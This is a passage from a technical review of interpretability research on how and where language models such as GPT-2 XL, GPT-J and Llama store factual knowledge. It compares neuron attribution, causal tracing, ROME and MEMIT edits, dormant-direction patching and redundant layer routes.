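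When Yona and colleagues reversed and tripled the output of the Barack Obama neuron, their measure of the model's recall about him fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. In tests of this kind, 131 of the 200 neurons affected their own entity selectively. They then replaced the name in a question with "X" and activated the entity's neuron there. The right answer was among the top five predictions for 63.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. The 63.3% figure is somewhat optimistic because they used only the 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, and chose the best activation strength for each entity.

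Misspellings, acronyms and translations of a name mostly led to the same neuron, which a cue in the name's spelling can't easily explain. There are exceptions, such as "Helen of Troy" and "Troy", which share a neuron though one is a person and the other a city. That neuron failed the selectivity test for Helen. More importantly, a neuron that works for questions about both Obama's wife and his birthplace identifies the subject, so it may be necessary for recalling a fact without storing that fact.

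*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports neurons tied to a relation regardless of the entity. Deactivating more of them impairs recall of more facts with that relation, and some are tied to several relations. These neurons would still be identified if the prompt changed from "is located in" to "stands in", so Dai and colleagues' filter would keep them.

A single neuron may also be the wrong unit of analysis. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that models store more facts than they have neurons, so one neuron must help store several facts, and a fact's signal may be spread over many neurons. It proposes using learned features instead, like those in attribution graphs. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2023) still analyze neurons, but distinguish "value neurons", which contribute directly to the prediction,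 from the "query neurons" that activate them. Either approach may identify the relevant components better, but features and query neurons can also depend on the prompt's wording.

Suppose, then, that a neuron scores highly for "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". Whether it would still score highly on other prompts depends on what it responds to. In idealised form:

| The neuron responds to | Same fact, new wording | Same subject, new relation | Same template, new subject |
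|---|---|---|---|
| The word "located" | No | No | Yes |
| The request for a city | Yes | No | Yes |
| The Eiffel Tower | Yes | Yes | No |
| This particular fact | Yes | No | No |

With one wording, all four neurons look the same, so we can't tell from the score whether a neuron is tied to the fact or to the wording. Testing a second wording rules out only the first row. Even the pattern in the last row could come from a French-looking name that matters only when the question is about location.

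## Weight edits and backup routes as tests of where a fact is stored

A learned fact must be stored in the weights, so changing them seems a more direct test of where it is stored than scoring neurons by their activations. If one MLP matrix in GPT-2 XL holds the Eiffel Tower's location, rewriting the right part of that matrix should make the model place the tower in Rome however the question is worded, and still place the Louvre in Paris. If the fact is stored elsewhere, one might expect the edit to fail, or to work only for one exact prompt.

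### Writing a new value into a matrix

Meng and colleagues designed Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, partly as a test of this kind. It relies on their picture of the MLP matrix $W_{proj}$ as a lookup table from keys to values. Let the columns of $K$ be the activation patterns for many subjects, and the columns of $V$ the outputs that belong to them, so that $WK \approx V$. To add a new key $k_*$ with the value $v_*$, ROME looks for the matrix $\hat{W}$ that minimises $\|\hat{W}K - V\|$ while giving exactly $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. The solution is

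$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where $C = KK^{\top}$ describes which neurons tend to be active together. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text.

The added term is a column multiplied by a row, so it is a rank-one matrix. For an input key $k$, it adds the vector $\Lambda$ multiplied by the number $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$. For $k_*$, this changes the output to $v_*$. For a key that has little in common with $k_*$, the number is close to zero and the output hardly changes.

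To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, one would do the following:

1. Put the tower's name after 50 short random texts and average the neuron activations at "Tower". This gives $k_*$.
2. Search for an MLP output at "Tower" that makes the model complete the prompt with "Rome", while its predictions after "The Eiffel Tower is a" stay close to the original ones. This gives $v_*$.
3. Put both into the formula and replace the matrix.

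No step checks whether the matrix contained anything about Paris. Step 2 searches for any output that leads the later layers to "Rome", and the formula then subtracts the layer's old output $Wk_*$, regardless of what it contained.

On 7,500 CounterFact records, ROME did better overall than the other methods that Meng and colleagues tried on GPT-2 XL. Some of their results, in percent, are:

| Method | New answer beats old | Same, with the prompt reworded | Old answer still beats new for neighbouring subjects |
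|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The edits also affected text that did not repeat the new fact. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. Both before and after the edit, it described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in astronomy.

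Meng and colleagues then tried ROME at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the last subject token, and edits at the 18th layer carried over best to rewordings. That layer is in the region that causal tracing had highlighted. They take this as evidence that they understand both where GPT-2 XL stores facts and how.

The results are good evidence that later layers read properties of the subject from its last token, and that a middle MLP can supply those properties in a form that works for many wordings. They are much weaker evidence about where the old fact was stored. For many test records, GPT-2 XL gave the false object a higher probability than the true one even before the edit. Yet ROME succeeded almost every time, and the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by 97.9 percentage points on average. An edit therefore seems to work even when there is no old fact to overwrite,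 so its success can't show whether the original "Paris" came from recall, a name cue or the template.

Meng and colleagues' own hypothesis, that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well, also weakens the inference. If they are right, an edit at the 18th layer could succeed even if the model had originally stored the tower's location in the 14th.

ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Editing the Space Needle's location in GPT-2 doesn't change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit. This fits the key-value picture, because the key comes from the subject's name. So what people would call one fact may be stored in at least two places.

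### Edit success and tracing, fact by fact

If tracing and editing both find where a model stores a fact, edits should work best in the layers where that fact's trace is strongest. Meng and colleagues report that the two methods match on average, which could happen even if they pointed to different layers for every individual fact. Hase and colleagues therefore compared the methods fact by fact, for the 652 facts they traced in GPT-J.

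They edited each fact with ROME at layer 6, the default for GPT-J, and separately at eight other layers from the first to the last. If $o'$ is the new answer, their measure of success is

$$\frac{P_{\text{edited}}(o') - P_{\text{original}}(o')}{1 - P_{\text{original}}(o')}$$

which is 1 if the edit makes the new answer certain and 0 if it changes nothing. For the strength of the trace at a layer, they took the largest effect at any token, as a fraction of the total effect.

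ROME and MEMIT, a later method that spreads the change over several layers, usually edit layers 4–9 of GPT-J. Many of the 652 traces peaked outside that range, but this didn't make those facts harder to edit. The correlation between trace strength and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers.

Hase and colleagues also measured how well the choice of layer and the tracing results predicted edit success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, tracing alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

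The 94.7% is weaker evidence than it seems, because edits scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failures at that layer. That leaves very little for tracing to explain. Scores on reworded prompts are a fairer test, because the choice of layer explains only 27.9% of their variance. Adding tracing raised this to only 30.3%.

The result was the same for the 74 facts with concentrated traces, where adding tracing raised the explained variance from 92.7% to 92.9%. This is evidence against another possible defense of tracing, that GPT-J spreads each fact over so many layers that every edit hits part of it. The result was also the same when Hase and colleagues located facts by setting MLP outputs at the subject's tokens to zero.

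Inserting a false answer may simply be the wrong task, since tracing is about the true one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four others, some closer to what tracing measures. For each task they used ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. The last column gives the largest increase in explained variance that tracing brought with any of the four methods, in percentage points:

| Task | Goal for "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" | Largest gain from tracing |
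|---|---|---|
| Original task | Make "Sweden" likely | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Make likely the answer that the model gives when the subject is noisy | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely although the subject is noisy | 3.2 |

Tracing helped most with fact forcing, a task that copies the set-up of tracing and has little practical use. Even there, the choice of layer mattered far more than the tracing results. The failure on fact erasure is the most surprising, because knowing where a fact is stored should help to delete it. On GPT-2 XL, Hase and colleagues tested only the original task and fact forcing, and reached the same conclusion.

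They infer that tracing shows where activations carry information, while editing shows where one can best intervene. They also stress that the mismatch doesn't refute tracing, which first drew attention to the last subject token, where ROME does work best on average. This seems right, since their test compares layers and provides little evidence about tokens. But edits work about as well where a fact's trace is weak, so a successful edit where the trace is strong is no extra evidence that the fact is stored there.

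It is less clear why edits work in so many layers. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers have added to the running vector. They find this puzzling because arbitrarily swapping a transformer's layers does great damage, which suggests that where information enters matters. Meng and colleagues, however, cite a finding that reordering layers makes little difference.

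### Edits that use a dormant direction

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) offers one explanation of how an edit can succeed in the wrong layer. The paper starts from a form of patching that replaces only an activation's component along a chosen direction.

Suppose an MLP has just two neurons. The first responds differently to the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, but $W_{proj}$ ignores it. The second would push the answer towards Rome if it were negative, but it is zero for both monuments. This MLP plays no part in telling the two apart. Now take the diagonal direction, along which an activation's position depends on the sum of the two numbers, and patch only that component from the Colosseum into the run on the Eiffel Tower:

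| Activation | First neuron (ignored) | Second neuron (affects the answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 2 | 0 |
| Colosseum | −2 | 0 |
| Eiffel Tower, whole activation replaced | −2 | 0 |
| Eiffel Tower, diagonal component replaced | 0 | −2 |

Replacing the whole activation has no effect on the answer. Replacing only the diagonal component changes the sum from 2 to −2 but keeps the difference between the two numbers at 2, so the second neuron becomes −2 and the model's answer shifts towards Rome. The patch converts variation that the network doesn't use into a signal along a normally dormant direction.

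In GPT-2 XL, each MLP's output matrix, $W_{proj}$, turns 6,400 neuron activations into 1,600 numbers, so at least 4,800 independent directions have no effect on the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues took pairs of facts, such as those about the tower and the Colosseum, and searched for a single direction along which a patch would change one answer into the other. The patches they found usually worked, but the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that $W_{proj}$ ignores. Replacing the MLP's whole activation had a negligible effect.

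A ROME edit computes one number from an MLP's neuron activations and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the MLP's output. The number can depend on activity that the original output matrix ignored. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME edits to GPT-2 XL with interventions along a single direction, and the two were very similar in layers 20–35. When the part of the direction that the original matrix ignored was removed, the interventions scored below 0.001 on Hase and colleagues' measure of success. The edits in these layers therefore probably work by using information about the subject that the unedited MLP discarded.

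Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in any MLP that lies between a component that writes some information to the running vector and one that reads it. In the task with John and Mary, they found one even after replacing an MLP's weights with random numbers, and a random MLP can't have stored anything the model learned. So an edit that succeeds by using a dormant direction doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited MLP. They don't consider using one a fault in an editing method, since an edit is supposed to change the model.

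The case is weaker for layer 18, which matters most because ROME's edits there carried over best to rewordings. That layer falls just below the range of layers 20–35. Makelov and colleagues also judged the approximation by its effect on the edited prompt and the overall disturbance to the MLP's output, but didn't check whether it carries over to rewordings as ROME's edits do.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that a good explanation can fail the test for it, and show this with a toy network that Makelov and colleagues had used. Its three hidden units have the values $x$, 0 and $x$, and its output is twice the second plus the third. The third unit carries the signal, since copying its value from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ changes the output from 1 to 5. But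 if one first removes the part of that unit's direction that has no effect on the output, the output only reaches 1.8, so the third unit would count as illusory under the test.

Wu and colleagues also object to the experiment on facts, because Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction fitted this way only has to force one particular answer, and it would probably not work for any other fact. They would fit a direction to many examples and test it on new ones.

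The toy network shows that the test can raise false alarms, but it doesn't explain why replacing the MLP's whole activation had so little effect in GPT-2 XL, since doing so in the toy network would change the output to 5. However, Meng and colleagues found that restoring any single MLP had almost no effect, so a fact spread over several MLPs could produce the same result. The objection to fitting a single pair is fair, but it also weakens ROME as evidence, because ROME fits $v_*$ to one new fact. The main text of the reply doesn't discuss ROME, and the reply doesn't refute the argument that an edit can succeed without finding the old fact.

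### More than one sufficient set of layers

Editing experiments usually assume that there is one place to find. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layers that a model needs to apply to a subject's name before it can give the right answer. They used two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B with 32 layers and Qwen3 8B with 36, and 2,000 CounterFact prompts that each model completed correctly. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the search works like this:

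1. Copy the vectors at the name's tokens after some layer into all higher layers, so that no later layer can develop them further. The lowest layer at which the model still answers "German" is the end point.
2. Record a run on the same prompt with Bill Gates as the subject.
3. Take the initial vectors for "Angela Merkel" and feed them directly into the highest layer that still leads to "German". The skipped layers get the activations for Bill Gates, so later words can't read anything about Merkel from them.
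4. Repeat from that layer until the end point.

Removing any layer from the resulting set loses the answer. It may not be the smallest such set, because the search always makes the longest possible jump and never undoes one.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average end point | layer 4.6 | layer 8.0 |
| Sets that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative set | 80.1% | 82.7% |
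| Average end point of the alternative | layer 13.9 | layer 18.1 |

Hochman and colleagues found alternative sets by letting the search continue past the original end point. These sets were longer and deeper. For about a third of the prompts, they could join the beginning of one set to the end of the other and still get the right answer.

Backup routes complicate any test that removes part of the model. If two sets of layers can each produce "Paris", blocking one may leave the answer intact even if those layers normally supply it. Deleting a fact would require finding every route, but an edit that inserts a new fact only has to outweigh their combined effect. That would help explain why edits succeed in so many places.

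Hochman and colleagues suggest a somewhat different explanation for the mismatch between tracing and editing, which is that an edit succeeds by changing a necessary stage of the computation, wherever the knowledge is stored. If GPT-J resembles their two models, this explanation fits its later edits less well, because those edits come after the name has had all the processing it needs. But Hochman and colleagues also found that putting the Bill Gates vectors into the layers above the end point destroyed the right answer in over 99% of cases. Later layers evidently still read from the name, so an edit there can override the answer without changing any step that retrieved it.

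Hochman and colleagues' main caveat is that the model may not use the alternatives in normal runs. The experiment forces it to use them, and they could be "degenerate remnants of the training process". The depth of the alternatives also depends on the method. When Hochman and colleagues gave the skipped layers the most recent Merkel vectors instead of the Gates ones, the alternative sets ended about three to four layers later, though the average number of layers hardly changed.

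Some layers in a set may hold no part of the fact and only join the pieces of the name, or change the format of a vector so that a later layer can use it. "Angela Merkel" and "Bill Gates" also differ in how German they sound, not only in what the model knows about them, so the necessary layers could be processing the sound of the name. The results are strong evidence against a single responsible layer in these two models, but they don't establish that the models store several copies of the facts themselves.

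### Models whose facts have a known location

Researchers can check a claim about where a fact is stored against the right answer in small models that they build or train for the purpose, but not in GPT-2 XL.

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, calculated an MLP's weights directly from a list of facts. Each fact links a key vector $k_i$ to a value vector $v_{f(i)}$, and the MLP $g$ stores the list if

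$$g(k_i)\cdot v_{f(i)} > g(k_i)\cdot v_j$$

for every wrong value $v_j$. This is the same as requiring the right answer to have the highest logit. One part of the MLP turns each key into a short code, and another expands the code into an output that favours the right value.

They then used fact-storing MLPs in single-layer transformers. When they replaced the whole MLP with one that stored different facts, the transformer output the new facts without further training, and its loss on unrelated tokens rose by only about 3%. This is much better evidence of storage than a ROME edit, because a whole set of facts moves with the component while the rest of the model keeps working.

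The same experiment suggests that a poor edit is weak evidence that the facts are stored elsewhere. When Dugan and colleagues changed a tenth of the facts, ROME, MEMIT and similar methods scored half as high as swapping the MLP, even though the facts were certainly in the MLP. This was a hard test for ROME, which was designed to change one fact at a time.

These models show that an MLP can store facts, but a transformer can also learn to store them elsewhere. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained small transformers on random facts with several relations per subject, and the transformers learned to store the facts in the subjects' embeddings. Each embedding was approximately a sum of vectors, one for each of the subject's attributes, and the MLP selected the attribute for the given relation.

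To confirm this, they froze the MLP and gave the subjects new embeddings that encoded different facts. The MLP handled the new facts without retraining, so it can't have been storing the old ones. But the answer still passes through the MLP, so disabling it would destroy recall, and changing its output for one subject and relation could presumably produce a new answer. Someone with only those two results might well conclude that the MLP stored the facts.

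GPT-2 XL can't store the Eiffel Tower's location in one embedding in this way, because "Eiffel" is split into several tokens and "Tower" is part of many other names. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that a similar structure might form in intermediate layers for names that span several tokens. Both kinds of swap are difficult in GPT-2 XL because the same MLPs and embeddings are also used for grammar, style and everything else the model has learned.
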